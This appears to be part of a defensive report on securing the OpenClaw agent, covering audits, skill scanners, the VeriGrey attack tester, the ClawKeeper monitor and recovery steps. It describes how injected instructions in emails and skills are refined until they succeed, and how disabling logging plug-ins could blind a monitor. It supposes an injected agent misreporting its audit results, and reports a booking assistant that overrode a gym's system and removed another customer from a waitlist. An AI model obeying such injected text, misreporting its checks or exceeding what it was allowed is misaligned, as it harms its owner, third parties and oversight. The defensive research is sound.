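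### OpenClaw's built-in audit

OpenClaw comes with an audit that the owner starts by typing a command. OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* recommends using it after any change to the settings and before making the gateway reachable from other machines. It covers these areas:

- **Network:** the address the gateway listens on, whether it requires a login, and whether the token or password is too short.
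- **Senders:** who can message the agent privately or in a group.
- **Tools:** what the agent can do, and whether strangers who message it could use its more powerful tools.
- **Sandbox:** whether it is on, and whether any setting weakens it.
- **Files:** who can read or change the settings, credentials and transcripts, and whether a service such as Dropbox is copying them elsewhere.
- **Plug-ins:** whether the owner has listed the permitted ones, and whether an installed version differs from the recorded one.
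- **Model:** whether it is an old or small model.

According to OpenClaw's *Security CLI*, an ordinary audit reads settings and files without loading installed plug-ins. Deep mode also tries to connect to the running gateway, scans the code of plug-ins and skills, and runs any checks that a plug-in provides for itself. A malicious plug-in could provide checks that always pass, so those results mean little unless the owner already trusts the plug-in.

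The code scan covers at most 500 source files per plug-in or skill. It also skips files larger than one mebibyte (about a million bytes), so it would skip the padded malware installer that Unit 42 found on ClawHub.

Automatic-fix mode changes very little. It switches open groups to an allowlist and stops other users of the computer from reading or changing sensitive files. It doesn't replace tokens, turn off tools, change the network address or remove plug-ins. These limits are sensible, since changing the network address automatically could lock the owner out. But an owner might reasonably expect a "fix" mode to do more, and could leave a serious problem in place as a result.

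OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* lists well over a hundred checks. These six give an idea of the range:

| What the audit finds | Severity | Does automatic-fix mode repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Other machines can connect to the gateway without a token or password | Critical | No |
| Anyone can send the agent private messages | Critical | No |
| Other users of the computer can change the settings file | Critical | Yes |
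| A small model can browse the web outside a sandbox | Critical or information only | No |
| The gateway's password has fewer than 24 characters | Warning | No |
| The owner has blocked the tools for changing files, but the agent can still change them by running commands | Warning | No |

The password check addresses the weakness behind ClawJacked. The check for small models is cruder because it relies on size, which only roughly predicts how easily injected text redirects a model. It applies to models with up to 300 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

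The severity of some findings depends on other settings. An agent that runs commands without restrictions may get a warning if only its owner can message it, but a critical finding if strangers can.

OpenClaw recommends making repairs in this order:

1. If an agent with tools is open to strangers, restrict who can message it, then restrict the tools.
2. Close any exposure to the public internet or the local network.
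3. Close remote access to the agent's browser, which is as powerful as access to the gateway.
4. Stop other users of the computer from reading the settings and credentials.
5. Load only trusted plug-ins.
6. Choose a modern model that resists injected instructions.

It makes sense to start with the first two steps because they deal with attackers who don't have to trick the model. Replacing the model comes last, but it may be one of the most useful changes for an agent that already accepts messages only from its owner.

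An audit can produce warnings when nothing is wrong. OpenClaw's audit can warn that programs run without approval, but the project describes this as a broad warning, not proof of a bug, because it chose that setting as the default. Code scans have the same problem. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a scan of OpenClaw that produced 680 findings, 615 of which the software automatically classified as likely false alarms. Most of these concerned powers that OpenClaw deliberately gives to plug-ins. An owner who doesn't know which powers are deliberate would find it hard to pick out the 65 findings worth reading.

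### The example agent, audited by hand

The following audit covers the example agent before its owner split it up. It is an illustration based on OpenClaw's documentation rather than an audit run on a real installation. It assumes that the owner has kept the default settings, uses a large, modern model and is the only person approved to message the agent.

Several settings need no changes. The gateway listens only on the laptop and requires a token, and an unknown sender gets a pairing code. The problems come from what the agent can do with the text it reads.

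| Finding | Why the combination matters | Repair | Does OpenClaw list a check for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs run outside a sandbox without approval | The agent reads strangers' email, and its credentials are on the same laptop | Turn on the sandbox for every session, with no network access | Yes, usually a warning |
| The agent can read mail and storage, and send mail | A stranger's email can ask for a private file | Use a mail connector with no tool for sending | No |
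| The agent can browse the web and read mail | It can put private text into a web address | Give browsing to a separate agent | Only for small models |
| The agent can install skills | A skill's script can open files on the laptop | Let only the owner install skills | Deep mode scans a skill's code after installation |
| The agent can write to people in any connected messaging app | An email can lead it to message the owner's contacts | Limit it to the current conversation | No |

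The last finding comes from a default setting. According to OpenClaw, an agent with the messaging tool can send messages to other conversations and through other apps unless the owner restricts this. An owner who talks to the agent on Telegram might not expect that it could message a colleague on Slack.

According to OpenClaw, its published list of checks isn't exhaustive, so the program may cover more than the last column shows. Based on the list, the built-in audit would probably report no critical problems with this agent, even though the stranger who hid a request for the lemon cake recipe in an invitation could still get the recipe.

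The cause is a gap between OpenClaw's advice and its checks. OpenClaw warns owners about harmful instructions in emails and web pages, but most of the checks that look at access and tools together test whether strangers can message the agent directly. A stranger's email to the owner doesn't count as open access.

The sandbox is the most urgent repair, because without it a malicious script may be able to read the mail token, which would undo the benefit of removing the send tool. Removing that tool should come next, because strangers send new text to the mailbox every day.

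OpenClaw also suggests protecting the mailbox with a "reader agent", which has read-only tools or none and summarises material from strangers. The main agent receives only the summary. This keeps the original text away from the powerful tools, but the reader agent could copy an injected instruction into its summary. The drafts-only agent is safer because it can't send anything even if it follows the instruction.

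### How accurate are skill scanners?

A configuration audit can show that a skill is installed, but not always whether it is harmful. OpenClaw's deep mode looks for suspicious code and installation details, so it may pass a skill whose harm comes from its written instructions. Specialised scanners also check the instructions.

In tests by Yang and colleagues, Cisco's scanner was the best of those used by a registry, but skill-vetter, which no registry used, did better overall. Skill-vetter is itself a skill that guides a coding agent through reviewing another skill's files and checking whether its permissions fit its stated purpose. Running on the Qwen3.6 model, it missed 7.0 percent of malicious skills and flagged 6.3 percent of harmless ones.

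Even with rates this good, most warnings could be false alarms, because most skills are harmless. If 1 skill in 100 were malicious, about one in eight of skill-vetter's warnings would be correct, compared with one in twenty for Cisco's scanner. Real results could also be worse than the test results, because only about a quarter of the malicious skills in the tests came from public registries and researchers had created the rest.

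The model a scanner uses can affect its accuracy as much as the choice of scanner. Yang and colleagues scored the scanners with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a scanner misses malicious skills or raises false alarms. On one set of skills, Tencent's scanner scored 0.79 with Qwen3.6 but 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4. An owner who sees only the scanner's name on a registry page can't tell which result to expect.

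Scanners also disagree because they look for different things. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that Cisco's scanner flagged 16.7 percent of the ClawHub skills it examined, while OpenClaw's own scanner flagged 41.9 percent. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9 percent were flagged by only one.

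VirusTotal searches files for known malware, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub classed as malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector flagged 14, though SkillSpector flagged about three quarters of the skills that ClawHub classed as suspicious. Koc and colleagues conclude that a registry shouldn't rely on any one scanner.

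Their figures don't show which scanner is more accurate. ClawHub's classification came from a language model that had already seen the scanners' results, so a scanner could influence the verdict used to judge it. The researchers also work for the OpenClaw Foundation, which runs the registry, and NVIDIA, which runs one of the scanners. They acknowledge that the labels aren't human judgments and plan to add human labels.

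*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) reports a small test with 13 malicious and 22 harmless skills. VirusTotal caught 1 of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 2 of the harmless ones. ClawScan, the registry's own scanner, caught 4 and wrongly flagged 1. A language model given a few worked examples caught 10 and wrongly flagged 2. With only 13 malicious skills, one more catch changes the detection rate by almost 8 percentage points, so the test is better evidence that malware scanners miss some kinds of harmful skill than of how often they miss them.

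### Testing the whole agent with VeriGrey

Neither a settings audit nor a skill scan shows what the agent does when it encounters an attack. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGrey*, describe software that tests this by attacking an agent repeatedly and learning from the failures:

1. VeriGrey plants an instruction in something the agent will read, gives the agent an ordinary task and records which tools it calls, in order.
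2. If the attack fails, a language model rewrites the instruction so that the harmful action seems necessary for the ordinary task.
3. VeriGrey keeps a failed version for further rewriting if it made the agent use its tools in a new way, since that version may be closer to success.
4. A separate check determines whether the harmful action took place.

The researchers compared VeriGrey with a simpler tester that rewrote instructions without using the record of tool calls. On AgentDojo, the simulated test set also used for CaMeL, each tester could run the agent up to 100 times per task. With GPT-4.1, VeriGrey found a working attack for 70.7 percent of the harmful goals, and the simpler tester found one for 37.7 percent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 47.4 percent for VeriGrey and 36.8 percent for the simpler tester.

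They then tested OpenClaw with ten malicious skills from ClawHub. Only one of the original skills succeeded, whichever of three models the agent used. After VeriGrey rewrote them, with up to 20 attempts each, all ten succeeded with Kimi K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2. In one case, the model identified a probable attack but kept running commands.

A test with only the original skills would therefore have made OpenClaw look much safer than it was. However, the results for the ten skills don't give a general success rate, because the researchers picked those skills from 74 candidates for harmful behaviour that would be visible in the agent's actions. The attacks also took place in a test, on models that are no longer the newest.

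Zhang and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate for VeriGrey. False alarms should be rare because VeriGrey reports a weakness only after the harmful action has happened, though a badly written check could still produce one. If VeriGrey finds no attack, the result is harder to interpret, because the next rewrite of the attack might have worked.

Whole-agent tests can also reveal a misleading setting. In a test of Gemini CLI, Google's programming agent, VeriGrey achieved nine of ten harmful goals and the simpler tester achieved six. The three extra attacks all exploited the agent's command-line tool, which was not limited to the project folder, although many of its file tools were. An owner who had checked only the file tools would have thought the agent couldn't reach the rest of the computer. OpenClaw's audit checks for a similar mismatch (the last check in the table above).

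The researchers also tested common defences, including one that had the model list the tools it needed before starting and then blocked all others. This reduced VeriGrey's attack success rate on a sample of AgentDojo tasks from 69.7 to 17.4 percent, while the agent's success at ordinary tasks without an attack fell only from 85.0 to 81.7 percent. A detector for injected text reduced the attack success rate to 21.6 percent, but it interrupted so much harmless work that the agent completed only 50.4 percent of ordinary tasks. Limiting tools was better on both counts, which supports removing the example agent's send tool before buying software that looks for suspicious emails.

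Most owners couldn't easily run a test like this, because it requires running the agent many times and having someone write the checks. The test should also use a copy of the agent with fake accounts, since a successful attack on the real agent would send real email.

### Monitoring the agent with ClawKeeper

A monitor can respond to problems that arise after an audit or test has finished. *ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for OpenClaw that combines written safety rules, a plug-in and a separate monitoring agent called the Watcher.

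The plug-in audits the settings, records the agent's activity and keeps digital fingerprints of important files to detect changes. The Watcher is a second copy of OpenClaw that doesn't do any of the owner's work. It receives a live record of the first agent's conversations and tool calls and can stop that agent or make it ask the owner before continuing.

The researchers wrote 140 attacks, 20 in each of seven categories, including prompt injection, leaked credentials, altered settings and malicious skills. They ran the attacks on a clean installation of OpenClaw with the GLM-5 model, and two people judged each result. ClawKeeper stopped 123 of the 140 attacks, with a rate between 85 and 90 percent in every category. Seven other security tools covered at most three categories each, and ClawKeeper beat the best of them by 15 to 45 percentage points.

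These results are promising, but the researchers designed both the system and the attacks, and they don't report a false-alarm rate. The judges counted a defence as successful only if it left legitimate functions intact, but all 140 cases were attacks, so the test can't measure how often ClawKeeper would interrupt ordinary work. In one demonstration, the Watcher paused the agent for making too many tool calls in one turn. That could stop a runaway agent, but it could also interrupt one sorting a large mailbox as requested.

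At least one warning from ClawKeeper's settings audit looks like a false alarm. In a sample report, the audit gave a high severity rating to a gateway set to listen on loopback, because the setting didn't spell out the address 127.0.0.1. OpenClaw uses the same setting in its own secure example.

The Watcher runs as a separate program, which gives it an advantage over a safety skill that an injected instruction could make the agent uninstall. However, it depends on plug-ins inside the agent to send it records of the agent's activity. An attacker who disabled those plug-ins could leave the Watcher with nothing to inspect, unless it treated missing records as a warning sign.

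Monitoring also has drawbacks that a settings audit doesn't. A Watcher on the owner's computer needs about as much computing power as a second agent. A cloud Watcher avoids this, but it receives the contents of the agent's sessions, which for the example agent would include the owner's email.

### What a clean result leaves open

An audit can confirm that a setting is valid without showing that it does what the owner wants. For example, an owner who wants to share a folder of recipes with the sandbox might share the whole documents folder. OpenClaw's audit flags shared system and credential folders, but it could miss a tax return in the documents folder. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) notes that OpenClaw's permissions apply at several levels, such as the whole installation, one agent or one tool, with complicated rules about which takes priority. An audit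 can also miss mistakes owners make with these rules.

The result also applies only to the moment of the audit. Afterward, the owner might approve a new sender, or a skill might download new instructions from its publisher. Fingerprints like ClawKeeper's can show that a file has changed, but someone still has to decide whether the change was intended. An email from a stranger can also redirect the model without changing any settings.

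OpenClaw's published checks cover who can read the stored tokens, but not what each token allows. The laptop could pass every check while the agent holds a token that can delete the whole mailbox. This access needs a separate check on the account provider's page of connected apps, where the owner can see and revoke it.

An audit may also leave out some findings, because OpenClaw lets owners suppress warnings they have accepted. When they do, the audit adds a notice that the results may be incomplete, and owners can't suppress that notice. An agent can also change the list of suppressed warnings by running a command. The usual approval rules apply to that command, but by default they don't require approval.

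An audit is least reliable when the owner asks the agent to run it on itself. The agent may run the real command, but the owner sees only the model's account of the output. If injected text has already redirected the model, it could leave out a critical finding or report a clean result without running the command. The owner can avoid this problem by running the command in a terminal and reading the output directly. Even that output can't be trusted if malware has taken over the owner's account on the laptop, because the malware could have altered the audit program too.

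## Who is responsible for a safe setup, and what should users do?

In most of the Muse and Grok Bot cases, the software worked roughly as designed, so it is unclear who should be held responsible for the results. Developers point to the permissions users granted, while critics blame the developers' defaults and consent screens.

### The dispute over responsibility

When it emerged that Muse could read Signal messages, Meta and Google both replied that users have to allow this kind of access. OpenClaw's trust model similarly leaves the person who runs the gateway to decide whom and what to trust. This position has some merit, because only the owner knows whether an agent should send mail or just read it, and an agent that could do nothing risky would be little help with email. People also run OpenClaw on their own machines, so its developers can't correct an owner's settings remotely.

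Critics reply that many people never choose their settings. In March 2026, China's cyber emergency centre called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile", according to China Daily (2026). That description was too harsh for the network settings of ordinary installations, but the sandbox and approval prompts are still off by default.

Some owners never decided to accept the defaults. China Daily reports that China's major cloud platforms all offered one-click installation of OpenClaw. A Chinese college's notice on using OpenClaw safely warned about strangers on social media who charge to install the agent and could plant a backdoor or steal keys during installation. Someone who pays for this service because they don't understand the software has hardly chosen its permissions.

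Expertise doesn't solve the problem either. If safe use depends on the owner understanding the risks, even Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, and Shane Mac, who runs a software company, didn't meet that standard.

### A guide for people without technical training

Zheng and colleagues wrote their OpenClaw guide for people such as students and office workers, and reduced the advice to seven steps on a one-page card. The guide is a good test of the developers' position because it shows how much the owner must still do after someone else has explained the risks in plain language.

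| Step | What the guide asks | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Limit privileges | Run OpenClaw under a standard user account, never as an administrator | The agent can still misuse any mailbox the owner connects |
| Check plug-ins | Install only from ClawHub and scan with Skill Vetter | ClawHub has hosted hundreds of malicious skills |
| Isolate browsing | Turn on the sandbox and reject unexpected actions after the agent reads a web page | The owner has to recognise which actions are unexpected |
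| Back up and confirm | Copy important files first and require confirmation for risky actions | Frequent prompts encourage automatic approval |
| Protect keys | Store keys in environment variables (values the computer passes to programs), not in chats | The instructions involve system dialogs or configuration files |
| Cap costs | Buy prepaid credit from the model provider | Few, if automatic top-ups are off |
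| Update carefully | Install security fixes at once, but wait three to five days for new features | One release can contain both |

The spending cap is probably the best of these steps for a beginner. When the credit runs out, the model provider stops the service, whether or not the owner has noticed a problem. The cap limits only the bill, but it takes just a few minutes to set up and requires no judgment afterwards.

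The advice to install skills only from the official store is much weaker, because the ClawHavoc skills came from there. Skill Vetter helps, but it also misses some malicious skills.

Zheng and colleagues also offer a skill that applies some of the security settings automatically. Owners download it from the researchers' website, but the guide tells them to install plug-ins only from ClawHub, so owners who follow that advice can't use the guide's main labour-saving tool. The skill also needs the power to change security settings, which an agent that reads strangers' email shouldn't have.

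The researchers haven't tested the guide on users and leave this to future work, so it is unknown whether an office worker who follows the card ends up with a safer agent or gives up when setting the environment variables.

A fair division of responsibility would depend on who can most easily prevent each problem. OpenClaw's developers could turn on the sandbox by default for everyone, whereas each owner would have to learn what a sandbox is before turning it on. A default sandbox would break some skills and annoy experienced users, but those users are also the best able to turn it off. Developers can't decide whether a particular owner's agent should read emails from a divorce lawyer. That choice belongs to the owner, provided the product makes clear that connecting the mailbox gives the agent access to those emails.

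### What authorities have done

The most detailed official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It is meant for organisations and gives developers, vendors and operators (those who run the agent) separate lists of duties, so it doesn't support putting the whole burden on any one of them.

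Developers should build in points where a person can approve, interrupt or reverse the agent's work, and should prevent the agent from changing its own privileges. Vendors and operators should set the agent to stop and ask when it is uncertain. Operators should grant only the access a task needs and expand it gradually. A household owner counts as an operator and, with OpenClaw, often also does the vendor's job of assembling the parts, but without a security team.

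The agencies also recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, though their guidance is voluntary. Taken literally, this would rule out connecting most personal mailboxes, which contain medical letters and password-reset links.

Chinese authorities issued several sets of advice about OpenClaw. On 11 March, a vulnerability database run by the industry ministry published "six dos and six don'ts", according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12): MIIT Warns of Security Risks in OpenClaw* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the guidance is to run the latest official version, limit its exposure to the internet and grant minimal permissions. It also advises users not to install OpenClaw from an administrator account, turn off its logs or add skills that require passwords.

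On 22 March, the cyber emergency centre and an industry association published guidelines for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). Including cloud providers makes sense, given how many people may have installed the agent through them. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore followed in May with its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026).

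China's workplace restrictions went further. The Straits Times' *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* cites unnamed people who said government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices about the software. Some employees could no longer install it on office computers or on personal phones connected to the company's network, while other notices required only prior approval. One source said a ban extended to the families of military personnel. The restrictions didn't amount to a national ban, since a district of Shenzhen proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) for developing OpenClaw applications.

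Ireland's Data Protection Commission has focused on what companies do with the data their agents collect. It oversees many large technology companies under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data*, citing Politico, reports that the social network X began using Grok Bot in late October to collect other people's data for training AI models. This could include holiday photos that someone had sent to a friend who uses the agent. The regulator asked X to suspend this collection, and X confirmed that it had.

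The reports about Grok Bot describe only a request from the regulator, which had been more forceful in an earlier dispute over Grok. The Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024) describes an urgent application to Ireland's High Court, during which X agreed to suspend its use of European users' public posts for training.

On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission announced that several companies had planned to train models on private messages obtained through agents and similar tools, but have now committed not to (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, 2026). It didn't name the companies. The regulator considers such training a breach of the GDPR and says it will take further action if necessary.

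| Measure | Whom it addresses | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance led by Australia | Organisations that develop, supply or run agents | No |
| Chinese advice on safe use | Users, companies, cloud providers and developers | Reports describe recommendations |
| Chinese workplace notices | Staff of some state bodies, companies and banks, and reportedly some relatives | Apparently, for those who received a ban or an approval rule |
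| Irish request about Grok Bot | X | It was a request, but the GDPR behind it is binding |
| Commitments not to train on private messages | Several unnamed companies | They are promises, again backed by the GDPR |

None of these measures requires OpenClaw or Meta to change a default permission. Outside the Chinese workplaces, any guidance for individual owners on how to set up an agent is only advisory.

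### People who never agreed to the agent

Connecting a mailbox to an agent also affects everyone who has written to the owner. The Irish regulator notes that these people are "likely to have no knowledge" of the agent or of what it might do with their data. They can't see its settings or revoke its token. A friend who emailed the owner about an illness in 2021 had no reason to expect that an agent might later read the message.

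The companies' commitments cover only training. An agent can still read a friend's message, pass it to a model provider and keep it in a transcript. The Irish commissioner Dale Sunderland said that operating agents isn't itself the problem, but that regulators must examine whether later uses of the data are lawful.

There is a reasonable case for letting an agent read a message to help its owner answer it. Senders arguably never had much control over their messages, since anyone who receives a letter can show it to a secretary, and mail companies have long scanned messages for spam. But this doesn't justify a company using the same message to train its next model, because the sender gets nothing from the training and the owner doesn't need it for the task.

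The GDPR protects people whose data a company handles, even if they aren't its customers. But it doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, so the friend would probably have a stronger complaint against the agent's company than against the owner. The friend would first have to find out that the agent exists.

An agent can also harm strangers without reading anything they wrote. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice in August about an ABC News report of an assistant that booked gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. The user hadn't explicitly approved the method, and the other customer had no say.

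Owners can reduce the effect on other people by not giving the agent access to private conversations and by telling people they regularly message that they use an agent. They should be especially careful with group chats.

### Setting up a new agent

Suppose an owner wants reminders about household bills. The following order keeps the agent away from real data until its limits are in place.

1. Choose one task whose mistakes are easy to undo. A false reminder is a nuisance, but a false payment may be hard to recover, so the agent should remind and not pay. If a calendar alert would do the job, the owner doesn't need an agent.

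2. Give the agent its own place to work. Newsgd's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers* reports that the March guidelines recommend a dedicated device or virtual machine for ordinary users. A separate standard account on the family computer is a weaker alternative. The software should come from the official source.

3. Create a separate mailbox for the agent, and have the main mailbox forward only the bills to it. A forwarding filter can pick out one company's messages, which a token's scope can't. The agent never receives the doctor's letters, even if its token covers the whole of the new mailbox.

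4. Grant the least access that the task needs. For reminders, this is permission to read the new mailbox and to message the owner. The agent doesn't need to browse the web, run programs or change its own settings. On a hosted product, the owner should refuse permission to read the screen or all notifications, and turn off background activity if possible.

5. Accept messages only from the owner, and start without any plug-ins. If one becomes necessary, add it alone and check what else it asks for. A bill reader that wants a password or a separate download isn't worth the risk.

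6. Test with invented bills and a made-up private file. A friend can email the agent's mailbox asking for the file. The owner should also try a large batch of messages, since Yue's small test inbox gave no warning of what happened with her real one. Finally, practise stopping the agent without using the chat. If it fails a test, remove the access that made the failure possible. Adding another warning to its instructions is less reliable.

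7. Save a copy of the working settings and memory, then connect the real bills. Once a month and after every update, check the connected accounts, permitted senders, plug-ins, scheduled jobs and saved memories. Revoke the agent's access when the task ends.

An agent that passes the test may still be fooled by a cleverer email. The separate mailbox is more important, because it leaves a fooled agent with only bills to disclose.

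Each new task needs its own decision about what the agent is allowed to do. If the owner later wants the agent to look for cheaper electricity, web browsing would give it a way to send out what it has read. A second agent could do the search instead, using only the current price, which the owner types in.

### Recovering after something goes wrong

If an owner suspects an intrusion, uninstalling the agent immediately may not stop it. A thief who has copied the mail token can still use it, and a forwarding rule keeps sending out new messages because it runs on the mail company's servers. A malicious skill may have left a scheduled task on the computer. Uninstalling can also destroy the transcripts that show what the agent did.

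The order of the recovery steps matters. For example, an owner who types new passwords into an infected laptop may be giving them to the attacker.

1. Stop the agent from outside the conversation. For OpenClaw, shut down the gateway on the machine where it runs, or disconnect that machine from the internet. For a hosted agent, use the company's controls to pause it and its background jobs. Keep the transcripts and logs.

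2. Use a different, trusted device to revoke the agent's access at each provider. Mail, storage, calendar and messaging services usually list connected apps or devices in their security settings. Sign out any browser sessions the agent used. Changing a password may not cancel tokens that the provider has already issued, so check the list even after doing so.

3. Replace every secret the agent could read. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences' *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, a security checklist, advises replacing all related keys. The same applies to the gateway's token and to passwords that the owner typed into a chat. If the agent had a card number, tell the bank. Don't put the new secrets on the old machine yet.

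4. Inspect the accounts for changes. In the mailbox, look at sent and deleted messages, forwarding rules, filters, and the recovery address or phone number. An intruder may have deleted the sent copies, so an empty folder proves little. Check shared files and recent purchases too. Warn anyone who received a false message or whose private information may have leaked.

5. Rebuild from a state that predates the problem. If malware may have run, erase the computer and reinstall its operating system first. Then install the current official version of the agent and restore the saved settings, or enter them again if it is unclear when the trouble began. Old skills and memory files shouldn't come back automatically, because they may contain the attacker's instructions. The owner can retype the few preferences worth keeping.

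6. Run the configuration audit from a terminal, repeat the tests with invented data, and reconnect one account at a time.

The owner of a hosted agent may not be able to inspect the cloud computer or confirm that its memory is clean. Deleting the agent and creating a new one is safer than continuing to use the old one, but the owner still has to ask the company what data it keeps.

Not every accident needs the full procedure. If an agent deletes mail by mistake and there is no sign of an intruder, the owner can wait to replace every key. The owner should stop the agent, revoke its permission to delete, and restore the messages before the provider empties the trash.
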